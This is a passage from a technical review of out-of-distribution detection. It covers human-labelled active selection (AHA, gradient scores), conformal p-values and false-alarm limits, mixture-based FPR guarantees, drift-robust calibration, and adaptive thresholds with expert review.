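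AHA's advantage over labelling the most outlier-like inputs shrinks when outliers are rare. When 30% of the wild data were outliers, AHA's FPR95 with 1,000 labels was 3.2%, compared with 5.4% for the other method. When 10% were outliers and 60% were noisy photographs, the figures were 7.3% and 8.1%. This is consistent with the counting rule. If known inputs outnumber outliers at every score, the count never falls, and the threshold ends up at the lowest score. AHA then uses the second half of its labels on the most outlier-like inputs, as the other method does.

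### Training on the labels

After labelling, AHA trains a classifier and a binary detector together. The combined loss is

$$R_{\text{class}}\big(D_{\text{in}}\cup D_{\text{known}}\big) + 10\,R_{\text{detect}}\big(D_{\text{in}},\,D_{\text{outlier}}\big)$$

where $D_{\text{known}}$ and $D_{\text{outlier}}$ are the wild inputs that the expert assigned to a known class and to none. The classifier learns from the original ID data and the newly labelled known inputs. The detector learns to give positive outputs to ID data and negative outputs to labelled outliers, and its output becomes the new score. The threshold still comes from ID data alone, so AHA guarantees no limit on the FPR, unlike the method of Vishwakarma and colleagues.

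The labelled noisy photographs appear only in the classifier's part of the loss, so the detector isn't directly trained to accept them. The experiments don't measure how often it does, because they measure the false-alarm rate only on ordinary ID images. They also count a noisy photograph as a success if the classifier labels it correctly, even if the detector would have flagged it. An operator who expects bad weather would need to know whether the system recognises a car in the snow and whether it still sends such photographs to a person for review.

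For the main experiment, Bai, Zhang and Nowak used half of the CIFAR-10 training images as labelled ID data and put the other half in the wild data. Noisy photographs made up 50% of the wild data and outliers 10%. They ran the experiment with each of five outlier datasets, using 1,000 labels each time. Averaged over the five datasets, AHA's FPR95 was 3.54%, against 19.33% for SCONE, and its accuracy on noisy photographs was 90.00%, against a printed 84.95%. SCONE's five accuracies average 84.07%, so AHA's advantage in accuracy is slightly larger than the printed figures show.

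| Method | Labels for wild data | Accuracy on noisy photographs | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with energy score | Uses no wild data | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 0 | 41.3% | 12.2% |
| Energy penalty | 0 | 31.1% | 8.8% |
| WOODS | 0 | 69.2% | 14.8% |
| SCONE | 0 | 84.1% | 19.3% |
| AHA | 1,000 | 90.0% | 3.5% |

SCONE's average uses an FPR95 of 10.86% on house numbers. One of the paper's tables gives 0.08% instead, which is AHA's result and was evidently copied by mistake.

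AHA also did well on larger images. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and nature photographs from iNaturalist as outliers, its FPR95 was 2.6%, compared with 10.5% for WOODS and 27.1% for SCONE. Its accuracy on shifted images was 72.7%, compared with 44.5% for WOODS and 65.3% for SCONE. It was slightly less accurate than SCONE on ordinary ID images (86.0% compared with 87.6%).

Across 19 kinds of distortion, with house numbers as the outliers, AHA's average accuracy was 92.1% and SCONE's was 90.3%. Random noise is among the distortions where labels help classification most. On images blurred as if by frosted glass, the labels raised accuracy from 69.3% to 80.5%. With changes in brightness or contrast, SCONE already classified more than 94% of images correctly, and AHA did marginally worse.

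### How much of the gain comes from AHA

AHA's improvement over SCONE could come from having labels or from choosing well which inputs to label. Labelling 1,000 random wild inputs separates the two effects. With textures as the outliers, FPR95 was 37.15% for SCONE, 9.45% for random labelling and 5.63% for AHA, so random labelling achieved almost nine-tenths of AHA's improvement. Accuracy on noisy photographs was 85.6% for SCONE, 89.2% for random labelling and 90.5% for AHA.

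A random sample of this size would contain only about 100 outliers and 500 noisy photographs. So few examples help a surprising amount, but the labelled outliers and the test outliers were all textures. With the other datasets, too, the labelled and test outliers were of the same kind, and the noise was of the same type in the wild and test data. The experiment shows that a detector can quickly learn to recognise a kind of outlier from labelled examples, but not how well it would handle a kind that appears after the labelling is finished.

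The WOODS experiments suggest that this difference could be very large, since the FPR95 on house numbers was 0.5% with matching wild outliers and 71.7% with random web images. Bai, Zhang and Nowak report no equivalent test for AHA. Their result is a fair guide if deployment keeps bringing the same few kinds of outlier. If new kinds keep appearing, the expert would have to keep labelling and the developer would have to keep retraining. Methods that only review inputs avoid this.

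SCONE is also a weak baseline for detection alone. The energy penalty had an average FPR95 of 8.8% on the same wild data without labels, so AHA's advantage is about five percentage points over the best unlabelled method, compared with sixteen over SCONE. However, the energy penalty is a poor alternative for inputs under covariate shift, because it lowered accuracy on the noisy photographs to 31%. The stronger argument for labels is that they improve detection and classification at the same time.

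The tests also assume that experts make no mistakes, because the labels come from the benchmark. A noisy photograph keeps the label of the clean original, even though a person who saw only the noisy version might not be able to tell what it shows. An expert who answers "none of these" for an unrecognisable car would teach the detector to reject cars. Developers therefore need a rule for such cases, perhaps letting experts skip inputs too degraded to classify.

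### Choosing inputs by their gradients

In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of mixture and the same training loss as AHA, but choose inputs differently. They measure how unusual an input is by the change it would make to the network if training continued on it.

The method first trains a classifier on ID data and computes the gradient of the loss for each training example. The average of these gradients, $\bar g$, is the reference gradient. Wild inputs have no labels, so the method treats the classifier's own prediction as the label and computes a gradient $g_i$ for each wild input. It subtracts the reference gradient and puts the differences $g_i - \bar g$ into the columns of a matrix. It then finds the direction $v$ of length 1 along which these differences are largest overall:

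$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_i \langle u,\, g_i-\bar g\rangle^2, \qquad d_i = \langle v,\, g_i-\bar g\rangle^2$$

This direction is the top singular vector of the matrix. The number $d_i$ is large for unusual inputs, so $-d_i$ can be used as a score that is higher for ID inputs.

Suppose four wild inputs have the differences (2, 1), (−2, −1), (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). The first two dominate the sum, so $v$ is (0.89, 0.45). The values of $d_i$ are 5, 5, 0.018 and 0.002. Because of the squaring, the method treats the first two inputs as equally unusual, although their differences point in opposite directions.

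The method assumes that ID inputs have gradients close to the reference and that outliers have different ones. But because it uses the prediction as the label, it can overlook confident mistakes, which are among the most useful ones for people to label. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, multiplied by the features. If the network is almost certain about an outlier, this difference is close to zero, and the outlier looks like an ID input.

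Bai, Du and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which inputs to label. Top-k sampling picks the inputs with the largest $d_i$. Near-boundary sampling picks those whose $d_i$ is closest to the value below which 95% of ID inputs lie, and mixed sampling combines the two. The table shows results with 100 labels, where the outliers were textures and made up 10% of the wild data.

| Sampling rule | ID | Noisy | Outliers | Accuracy on noisy photographs | FPR95 |
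|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0 | 57 | 43 | 86.6% | 22.2% |
| Near-boundary | 44 | 50 | 6 | 85.1% | 41.7% |
| Mixed | 25 | 51 | 24 | 85.4% | 36.2% |

Near-boundary sampling found only six outliers, too few to train a good detector. Top-k sampling did better on both measures, and Bai, Du and colleagues used it for the main results. Its FPR95 fell to 7.5% with 500 labels, 4.9% with 1,000 and 3.6% with 2,000. Accuracy on noisy photographs was 90.3% with 1,000 labels. In a separate check, training on 50,000 labelled noisy photographs gave 92.8%, so adding many more labels would improve accuracy only slightly for this kind of shift.

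### The generalisation bound

The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee for the classifier's error on covariate-shifted inputs. Leaving out the terms that shrink as the number of labels grows, the simplified theorem has the form

$$R_{\text{covariate}}(\hat w) \le R_{\text{covariate}}(w^*) + 2\,\Delta + 2\gamma + 2M$$

Here $\hat w$ is the trained classifier, $w^*$ is the best possible classifier for shifted inputs and γ is the lowest possible error on ID data. Δ is the largest difference between the average gradients on ID data and on the labelled shifted inputs, and $M$ is an upper bound on the loss.

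No classifier can have a loss above $M$, so a bound that includes the term $2M$ is uninformative. The full version in the appendix multiplies this term by the weight of ID data in training, but the bound is still uninformative unless that weight is below one half. The theorem also doesn't cover the detector.

Even without this problem, the bound would not justify choosing inputs with unusual gradients, because such inputs tend to increase Δ, which weakens the guarantee. They are labelled because the network can learn more from them, which the theorem doesn't measure. An empirical check on three kinds of distortion is also inconclusive. In the printed results, accuracy is higher where Δ is larger, the opposite of what the bound suggests, but a comparison with the paper's other results indicates that two of the accuracies have been swapped.

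### Gradient-based selection compared with AHA

Across the same five outlier datasets, top-k sampling by gradient had an average FPR95 of 4.2% and an accuracy of 89.9% on noisy photographs, compared with 3.5% and 90.0% for AHA. Almost all of the difference in FPR95 comes from the Places365 scenes, where top-k sampling had 15.7% and AHA had 11.9%.

AHA's main results also use the gradient-based score, so the two methods differ mainly in which part of the ranking they select for labelling. Both papers also report results with other scores, using 1,000 labels and textures as the outliers. These scores include margin, the gap between the two largest class probabilities, and entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

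| Score used to rank the wild data | FPR95, top-k | FPR95, AHA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Entropy | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| Margin | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Energy | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Gradient | 4.9% | 5.6% |

Labelling the inputs that the energy score ranked as most outlier-like did worse than labelling random inputs, which gave an FPR95 of 9.5%. AHA's search improved on top-k sampling with every score except the gradient-based one. Its FPR95 was lowest with the margin, which is much simpler to compute than the gradients.

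The two papers report different FPR95s for top-k sampling by energy with the same budget and mixture, 10.9% in one and 7.5% in the other. That gap is larger than the difference between AHA and top-k sampling for most of the scores, so the experiments don't reliably rank the two methods. AHA's search looks safer when the quality of the score is uncertain, but a developer who already computes gradients could reasonably use the simpler top-k rule.

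## Error guarantees without expert labels

Retraining on labelled inputs can greatly improve a detector, but it sets no limit on either error rate. Clean ID data are enough to limit the false-alarm rate. Limiting the FPR without expert labels also requires wild data and some knowledge of how many outliers they contain.

### Limiting false alarms with ID data

The usual rule puts the threshold where 95% of held-out ID scores lie above it. Those inputs are only a sample, so the rule alone proves nothing about future inputs. Conformal p-values supply the proof. The developer sets aside $n$ ID inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compares each new input with them:

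$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \le S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The numerator of the p-value $p(x)$ is one plus the number of calibration scores at or below the new score. The detector flags the input if $p(x) \le 0.05$. With 99 calibration inputs, three of which score at or below the new input, the p-value is 4/100, so the detector flags the input.

The proof assumes that a new ID input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to be the lowest of the $n+1$ scores, the second lowest, and so on. A score of rank $r$ has the p-value $r/(n+1)$, so

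$$P\big(p(x)\le 0.05\big) = \frac{\lfloor 0.05\,(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1} \le 0.05$$

Ties can only raise the p-value, so the limit still holds.

In practice, the conformal rule is almost the same as the usual rule. With 100 calibration scores, the usual rule flags anything below the sixth-lowest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 6/101, or 5.9%. The conformal rule uses the fifth-lowest score, which gives 5.0%. With 10,000 scores the difference is negligible. No p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs, so a false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 19 calibration inputs and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

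### The average calibration set and the one in hand

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one set, which may give a higher rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines how much the rate varies between sets. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the false-alarm rate for a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $n$ is the number of calibration inputs and $\ell = \lfloor 0.05(n+1)\rfloor$. With 99 calibration inputs, about 9% of sets give a false-alarm rate above 8%. With 999 inputs, about 8% of sets give a rate above 6%.

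A stricter cut-off gives a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use. With 999 calibration inputs, an operator who flags at $p \le 0.041$ can be 90% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Bates and colleagues provide a correction that holds for all cut-offs at once, so the operator can choose one after seeing the scores. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. With higher p-values, the detector flags fewer inputs and so catches fewer outliers.

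Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. In the earlier example with 100 outliers among 10,000 inputs, a false-alarm rate of 5% meant that 495 of the roughly 570 flagged inputs were ID. Many conformal methods therefore limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ new inputs, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $r/m$ times the chosen limit, and flags the $r$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

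Bates and colleagues proved that this works on average with conformal p-values, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. A guarantee for the particular calibration set being used is stricter, but it can mean catching fewer outliers. In a test on handwritten digits with an FDR limit of 20%, the detector caught 41.7% of outliers under the average guarantee, but a tenth of the calibration sets had an FDR of 26.6% or more. Under the stricter guarantee, that 26.6% fell to 17.3%, but the detector caught only 9.6% of outliers. On the Shuttle dataset, where the outliers are easy to detect, it caught 98% under either guarantee.

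Recent methods relax some of the assumptions. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use the fact that outliers often cluster in time or space. Favouring inputs from times or places where outliers seem likely breaks full exchangeability, so they pair each new input with a clean ID input and require only that the two be interchangeable if the new one is ID. This requires one extra clean input for each input tested. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) covers inputs that are unusual only in their context, but assumes independent draws from one distribution. *MMDCP* (2025) allows the proportions of the known classes to change in deployment, provided that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. All three limit false discoveries, but a detector can meet that guarantee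 by flagging nothing and missing every outlier.

### Why ID data cannot limit the FPR

The conformal proof does not use the distribution of the outliers or the quality of the score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. A detector that scored every input at random would satisfy the guarantee, but it would flag 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs, so its FPR would be 95%.

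No calculation based on ID scans alone can solve the problem. Suppose two hospitals have identical distributions of ID scans and use the same detector. Every outlier scores below the threshold at the first hospital and above it at the second. Any calculation based on ID scans gives the same result at both, but the FPR is 0% at one and 100% at the other. The only upper bound on the FPR that holds at both is 100%, unless the detector accepts nothing.

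Benchmark results vary nearly as widely. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, cite FPRs from 32% to 91% on OpenOOD with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and thresholds set for a TPR of 95%. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proves a limit on its detector's false alarms but acknowledges that choosing a threshold to balance the two errors requires OOD data. Vishwakarma and colleagues get such data from expert labels.

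### Wild data with a known share of outliers

Unlabelled data can replace labelled outliers under some conditions. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, showed that a detector given both clean and unlabelled data can approach the best possible performance whatever the distribution of the outliers. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, used this kind of data to set a limit on missed outliers. The limit is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with high probability and up to a small error. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who introduced outlier exposure in the same year, co-wrote the paper.

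Suppose a share $a$ of the wild inputs are outliers. Let $F_0(\tau)$, $F_m(\tau)$ and $F_a(\tau)$ be the shares of clean ID inputs, wild inputs and outliers that score below a threshold $\tau$, and that the detector therefore flags. The wild data are a mixture, so

$$F_m = (1-a)\,F_0 + a\,F_a \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad F_a = \frac{F_m-(1-a)\,F_0}{a}$$

The operator can measure $F_m$ and $F_0$ without labelling any wild input. If $a$ is 0.1 and the detector flags 20% of wild inputs and 13% of clean ones, it catches (0.20 − 0.9 × 0.13)/0.1 = 83% of the outliers, so the FPR is 17%. WOODS uses the same mixture equation to train a detector, since it can lower the FPR without knowing its value.

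The algorithm computes this estimate at every candidate threshold and chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of outliers caught reaches the target, such as 95%. The guarantee still holds with a poor scoring function, but the threshold must be higher, which causes more false alarms.

As with WOODS, rare outliers magnify measurement errors. Here an error of 0.01 in the wild share moves the answer by 10 percentage points, and the same error in the clean share moves it by 9. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues use a standard inequality for how far a sample's distribution can stray from the true one. They show that the FPR is at most $q+\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the algorithm aims for an FPR of $q$ and each dataset has

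$$n > \frac{C}{2}\left(\frac{2-a}{a\,\epsilon}\right)^2$$

inputs, where $C = \ln 2 - \ln\big(1-\sqrt{1-\delta}\big)$ depends only on the confidence required and is about 4.4 for 95%. To keep the FPR below 10% with 95% confidence, setting $q$ and $\epsilon$ to 0.05, each dataset needs about 7,900 inputs if half the wild data are outliers, 315,000 if a tenth are, and 35 million if one in a hundred is.

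These sample sizes are for the worst case, and far smaller samples often come close to the target. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with a standard anomaly detector, aiming to catch 98% of outliers. The table shows averages over 100 runs. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at the threshold that would catch exactly 98%.

| Share of outliers | Inputs per dataset | Outliers caught | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate, ideal threshold |
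|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71.0% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 93.2% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 97.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 97.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The first row fails because 100 wild inputs contain only about one outlier. With a 95% target, false-alarm rates on six real datasets ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending mostly on how well the score separated the classes.

The guarantee also assumes that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the wild data, though the proportion of outliers may change. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a survey of freshwater insects, where scientists may know roughly how many specimens belong to unfamiliar species. They say it does not hold for adversaries, who can change what they send.

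### When the share is uncertain

An upper limit on $a$ is enough for the guarantee. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$F_a = F_0 + \frac{F_m-F_0}{a}$$

If the detector flags wild inputs at least as often as clean ones at every threshold, a larger $a$ gives a lower estimate of the share of outliers caught. An operator who assumes $a$ is 0.15 when it is actually 0.10 gets an estimate of 60% instead of 83%, and raises the threshold further than necessary. The FPR stays within its limit, but false alarms increase. An operator who knows nothing about $a$ can only safely assume it is 1. The estimate then equals $F_m$, so the operator has to flag 95% of all wild inputs.

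Even a small overestimate of $a$ can raise the false-alarm rate much more than the share of outliers caught. When Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues set $a$ too high by 0.002 to 0.010, the share of outliers caught rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, while the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

Estimates of $a$ from the data tend to be too low, which makes the detector look better than it is. A detector can't catch more than 100% of outliers, so the formula implies that $a$ is at least $(F_m-F_0)/(1-F_0)$, or 8% in the example. This is only a lower limit, because some outliers may score just like ID inputs, and the comparison can't detect those. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a lower limit of this kind that needs no assumption about the distributions. Using 8% as $a$ in the formula would suggest that the detector catches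 every outlier, when it actually misses 17%.

Estimating the ID share exactly requires a further assumption. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses best-bin estimation. In OOD detection, this method would divide the share of wild inputs above each threshold by the share of clean inputs above it, and take the smallest ratio as the ID share. In the example, 80% of wild inputs and 87% of clean ones are above the threshold, which gives a ratio of 0.92, while the true ID share is 0.90. The estimate is exact only if some threshold has ID inputs above it but no outliers, which the operator can't check without labels.

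Clean ID data aren't necessary if the operator has two wild datasets with different known shares of outliers. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) gives the formulas for recovering both distributions. If the shares are 0.3 and 0.1, the outlier distribution is 4.5 times the first mixture minus 3.5 times the second. The sampling error in each mixture is multiplied by the same factor as the mixture itself.

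### When the ID data are contaminated or out of date

Calibration data may contain unnoticed outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes the detector flag too few inputs if the outliers tend to have lower scores than ID inputs. Suppose 50 of 999 calibration inputs are outliers and score below all the others. With a false-alarm limit of 2%, the detector flags a new input only if its score is among the lowest 20 of 1,000. It never flags an ID input, but it catches only 20 in 51 new outliers of the same kind (39%), even though the score separates them perfectly from ID inputs.

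Deleting the lowest calibration scores without checking them can break the guarantee. If the calibration set contains no outliers and the developer removes the lowest 5% of scores, a nominal false-alarm rate of 2% becomes about 7%. Bashari and colleagues instead have people label the most suspicious calibration inputs and remove only the confirmed outliers.

Drift in the ID data is a more serious problem for both kinds of guarantee. Suppose the detector flags 13% of the old clean inputs but 15% of current ID inputs. If it flags 20% of wild inputs and $a$ is 0.1, the formula still gives an outlier detection rate of 83%, but the true rate is 65%.

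*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested 96 combinations of models and datasets and found that thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate produced an average rate of 19.4%. The paper's remedy, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), sets the threshold on the unlabelled stream instead. If at most 20% of the stream are outliers, at least 80% are ID, and the detector can flag the lowest 8% of scores. Even if all the flagged inputs were ID, they would make up at most 8/80, or 10%, of the ID inputs. CDC adds a small allowance for sampling error.

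CDC assumes that the recent inputs are independent draws from the current mixture and that the operator has an upper limit on the share of outliers. If the limit is set by policy, the guarantee needs no assumption about what the outliers look like. CDC can also estimate the limit from conformal p-values, but this requires a condition on drift and outliers that nobody can verify without labels. In 1,695 test runs with clear drift and at most 10% outliers, the version that uses this estimate averaged a false-alarm rate of 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. It typically caught about two-thirds as many outliers as a threshold set with correct labels.

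Balachandran also proved that some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose the false-alarm limit is 10% and there are two streams. The first has no outliers, but an extra 5% of its inputs are ID inputs that have drifted into the range of the lowest tenth of the old ID scores. In the second, the ID data haven't changed, but 5% of the inputs are outliers whose scores are spread over that range in the same way. In each stream, 14.5% of the inputs score in that range, and the two streams can't be told apart without labels.

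A detector that respects the limit in the first stream can flag at most 10% of that stream, which is 69% of that range. It must treat the second stream the same way, so it misses at least 31% of the outliers there. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues can guarantee a lower FPR only because they assume that the ID data don't drift.

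## Setting the threshold from expert labels

Expert labels let an operator limit the FPR without knowing the share of outliers or assuming that the ID data stay the same. Vishwakarma and colleagues use these labels to adjust the threshold while the detector is running. Their scoring function stays fixed, so later work calls the method FSAT, for "fixed scoring, adaptive threshold". Lin's workshop paper, *Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human-in-the-Loop*, had already set the target of keeping the FPR at or below 5%.

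The ideal threshold is the lowest one that respects the FPR limit α:

$$\tau^* = \min\{\tau : \text{FPR}(\tau)\le\alpha\}$$

Any higher threshold would also be safe but would give the expert more work. Since the true FPR is unknown, the method starts with a threshold far above $\tau^*$ and lowers it as labels accumulate.

### The algorithm

The operator chooses the limit α, a failure probability δ and a sampling rate p. The method then works as follows:

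1. Set the threshold above every possible score, so that the expert reviews everything.
2. Score the next input. If the score is at or below the threshold, flag the input and send it to the expert.
3. If the score is above the threshold, accept the input, but still send it to the expert with probability p.
4. If the expert says that the input is an outlier, store its score with a weight, which is 1 if the detector flagged it and 1/p if it was a sampled accepted input.
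5. Use the stored scores to estimate the FPR at every threshold on a fine grid.
6. Add a margin for sampling error, and move to the lowest threshold where the estimate plus the margin is at most α. If there is none, keep reviewing everything.
7. Return to step 2.

Step 3 is called importance sampling. The weights correct for the fact that the expert sees only some of the accepted outliers:

$$\widehat{\text{FPR}}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i>\tau\}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

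The sums run over the confirmed outliers, with scores $s_i$ and weights $w_i$. Suppose 1,000 outliers arrive, the detector flags 950 and accepts 50, and p is 0.2. The expert sees all 950 flagged outliers and about 10 of the 50 accepted ones. Each of those 10 has a weight of 5, so the estimated fraction of outliers accepted is 50/1,000 = 5%, which is correct. Without weights, the estimate would be 10/960, or about 1%.

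The same scores give estimates for thresholds the detector has never used. If 40 of the flagged outliers score above a lower threshold, the estimate for that threshold is (50 + 40)/1,000 = 9%.

This formula comes from Yamada and colleagues, who corrected a detail of the 2024 method. The original method divides by the number of outliers. The proof that its estimate is unbiased requires the number of all outliers that arrived, which the operator doesn't know because most accepted inputs have no label. Dividing by the number of confirmed outliers instead gives 50/960, or 5.2%, which is a small error on the safe side.

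### Why an ordinary confidence interval is not enough

An estimate can be too low by chance, so if the detector used it without a margin, it would sometimes choose a threshold that lets through too many outliers. A standard confidence interval would not fix this, for three reasons.

Most confidence bounds assume independent samples, but the samples here are dependent. Whether an accepted outlier gets a label depends on the current threshold, which depends on earlier labels.

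The weights solve much of this problem. An outlier above the current threshold gets a label with probability p and, if labeled, counts 1/p times, so on average it counts once. An outlier below the threshold always counts once. The next outlier's expected count is therefore one, whatever the threshold is and whatever has happened so far, so the accumulated error has no tendency to rise or fall. Such a process is called a martingale, and there are confidence bounds for martingales that don't require independence.

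The second reason is that the method checks its estimate after every input. A 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time at a single sample size chosen in advance. An interval recomputed after every label will eventually miss it if the process continues long enough. The margin therefore has to be wider, and by the law of the iterated logarithm it must shrink like $\sqrt{\log\log n / n}$ for $n$ samples instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The extra factor grows very slowly, since $\log\log n$ is 1.9 for a thousand samples and 2.6 for a million.

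Finally, the method picks the lowest threshold that passes, so it tends to pick one where the estimate happens to be too low. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use a margin that holds simultaneously for every threshold on the grid and at every time.

### The guarantee

Let $N$ be the number of outliers the expert has confirmed, β the share of them that came from sampling accepted inputs, and $L$ the number of thresholds on the grid. The margin is

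$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2\log\log\frac{3cN}{2}+\log\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}, \qquad c = 1-\beta+\frac{\beta}{p^2}$$

The factor $c$ accounts for the large weights. It is 1 while the expert reviews everything and roughly $1 + \text{FPR}/p$ later, which is 1.25 for an FPR of 5% and $p = 0.2$.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a mixture of ID data and outliers that never changes. It also assumes that extreme scores are about as rare as under a normal distribution. It then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

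- the FPR stays at or below α at all times, once the expert has confirmed a minimum number of outliers (about 640 for δ = 0.2);
- the method finds a usable threshold after a number of inputs that grows roughly in proportion to $1/(\pi\alpha^2)$, where π is the share of outliers;
- the FPR comes within η of the limit after a number of inputs that grows roughly in proportion to $1/(\pi\eta^2)$, provided that the estimate is itself close to the limit by then.

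Being close to the limit is desirable here, because an FPR far below 5% means that the threshold is higher than necessary.

The proof appears to have a gap. The martingale theorem it uses requires the limit on each step's size to be fixed in advance. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead use the sizes that occurred, which are 1 for a flagged outlier and 1/p for a sampled one, and these can't be known in advance because the next outlier could be either kind. Assuming 1/p for every step would close the gap, but with p = 0.2 it would raise $c$ from 1.25 to 25 and make the margin more than four times as wide. The gap doesn't affect the first threshold, because every weight is 1 until then.

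### How many labels the first threshold needs

The experiments don't use the margin from the theorem. Vishwakarma and colleagues found it too pessimistic and replaced it with a heuristic margin of a similar form:

$$\tilde\psi = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{c}{N}\left[\log\log(0.75\,cN)+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right]}$$

The detector can't accept anything until the margin is at most α, because even a threshold above every known outlier has an estimate of 0% plus the margin. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.2 and $c$ = 1, the condition becomes

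$$N \ge 100\,\big[\log\log(0.75N)+1.61\big]$$

This holds with about 330 or more outliers. The proven margin with 1,000 thresholds requires roughly 17,000 outliers. The table converts both counts into the number of inputs the expert must review before the detector accepts its first one. The measured times are averages over ten runs.

| Share of outliers | Heuristic margin, calculated | Heuristic margin, measured | Proven margin, calculated |
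|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,660 | 1,770 | 85,000 |
| 10% | 3,320 | 3,549 | 170,000 |
| 5% | 6,640 | 7,054 | 340,000 |
| 2.5% | 13,300 | 14,167 | 680,000 |

The measured times correspond to about 354 outliers in every row, so the time needed depends almost entirely on how long it takes to collect the outliers. The runs on artificial data had 100,000 inputs. With the proven margin, the expert would have reviewed most of the stream even when 20% of the inputs were outliers, and all of it at the lower shares.

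A stricter FPR limit requires many more outliers. For α = 1%, the heuristic margin needs about 9,500 outliers instead of 330, while for α = 10% it needs about 75. A failure probability of δ = 0.2 allows a 20% chance that the FPR exceeds the limit at some point, which is a lot for a medical system. Reducing δ to 0.05 raises the requirement only from 330 to about 480 outliers.

### How safe the heuristic margin is

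To choose the constants in the heuristic margin, Vishwakarma and colleagues simulated 100 runs of 10,000 fair coin tosses. They measured how often the margin around the observed share of heads failed to include 50%, and picked constants that kept the average failure rate below 5%. As described, this rate measures failures at individual times. The guarantee is supposed to limit the chance of at least one failure during a run, which is higher.

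On the other hand, an error that occurs 5% of the time varies less than one that occurs half the time. If the true FPR is 5% and the expert has seen 330 outliers with full review, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The margin of 5 points is about four times as large, so the first threshold is very likely to be safe.

The protection weakens once the detector accepts inputs. With p = 0.2, an accepted outlier counts either five times or not at all, which more than doubles the standard deviation for a given number of outliers. The heuristic margin then shrinks to about two standard deviations, which is reasonable for a single check but not strong for a detector that checks after every input.

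### Proofs that need fewer labels

Much of the gap between the proof and the experiments comes from the method of proof. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, prove a similar guarantee by imagining a bet against each threshold. They designed the method for prediction sets, which list several possible labels for an input, but it also works for the FPR when the expert reviews every input.

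The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the FPR at a threshold τ is below α. After each confirmed outlier with score $s$, the money is multiplied by

$$1 + b\,\big(\alpha-\mathbf{1}\{s>\tau\}\big)$$

where $b$ is the size of the bet. With $b$ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the money grows by 2.5% if the threshold catches the outlier and falls by 47.5% if it doesn't. If the true FPR is α or more, the bettor can't expect to gain. A theorem by Jean Ville then limits the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. A threshold passes once the money has reached that level for it and for all higher thresholds.

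For δ = 0.2, the money must reach 5, which happens once the threshold catches 66 outliers in a row. This is a fifth of what the heuristic margin needs, and the guarantee is proven. A threshold with a true FPR of 2% would typically pass after about 140 outliers, compared with almost 1,000 under the heuristic margin. Xu and colleagues also allow sampled labels weighted by 1/p, but these require smaller bets, so the money grows more slowly.

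Their proof only has to limit the error at the borderline threshold, where the FPR is exactly α, so it doesn't need a separate allowance for each threshold on the grid. The FPR can only fall as the threshold rises, so the method can choose an unsafe threshold only if the bet has also succeeded at the borderline. The same reasoning applies to the margin of Vishwakarma and colleagues. Removing the number of thresholds from that margin would reduce the 17,000 outliers to about 8,000.

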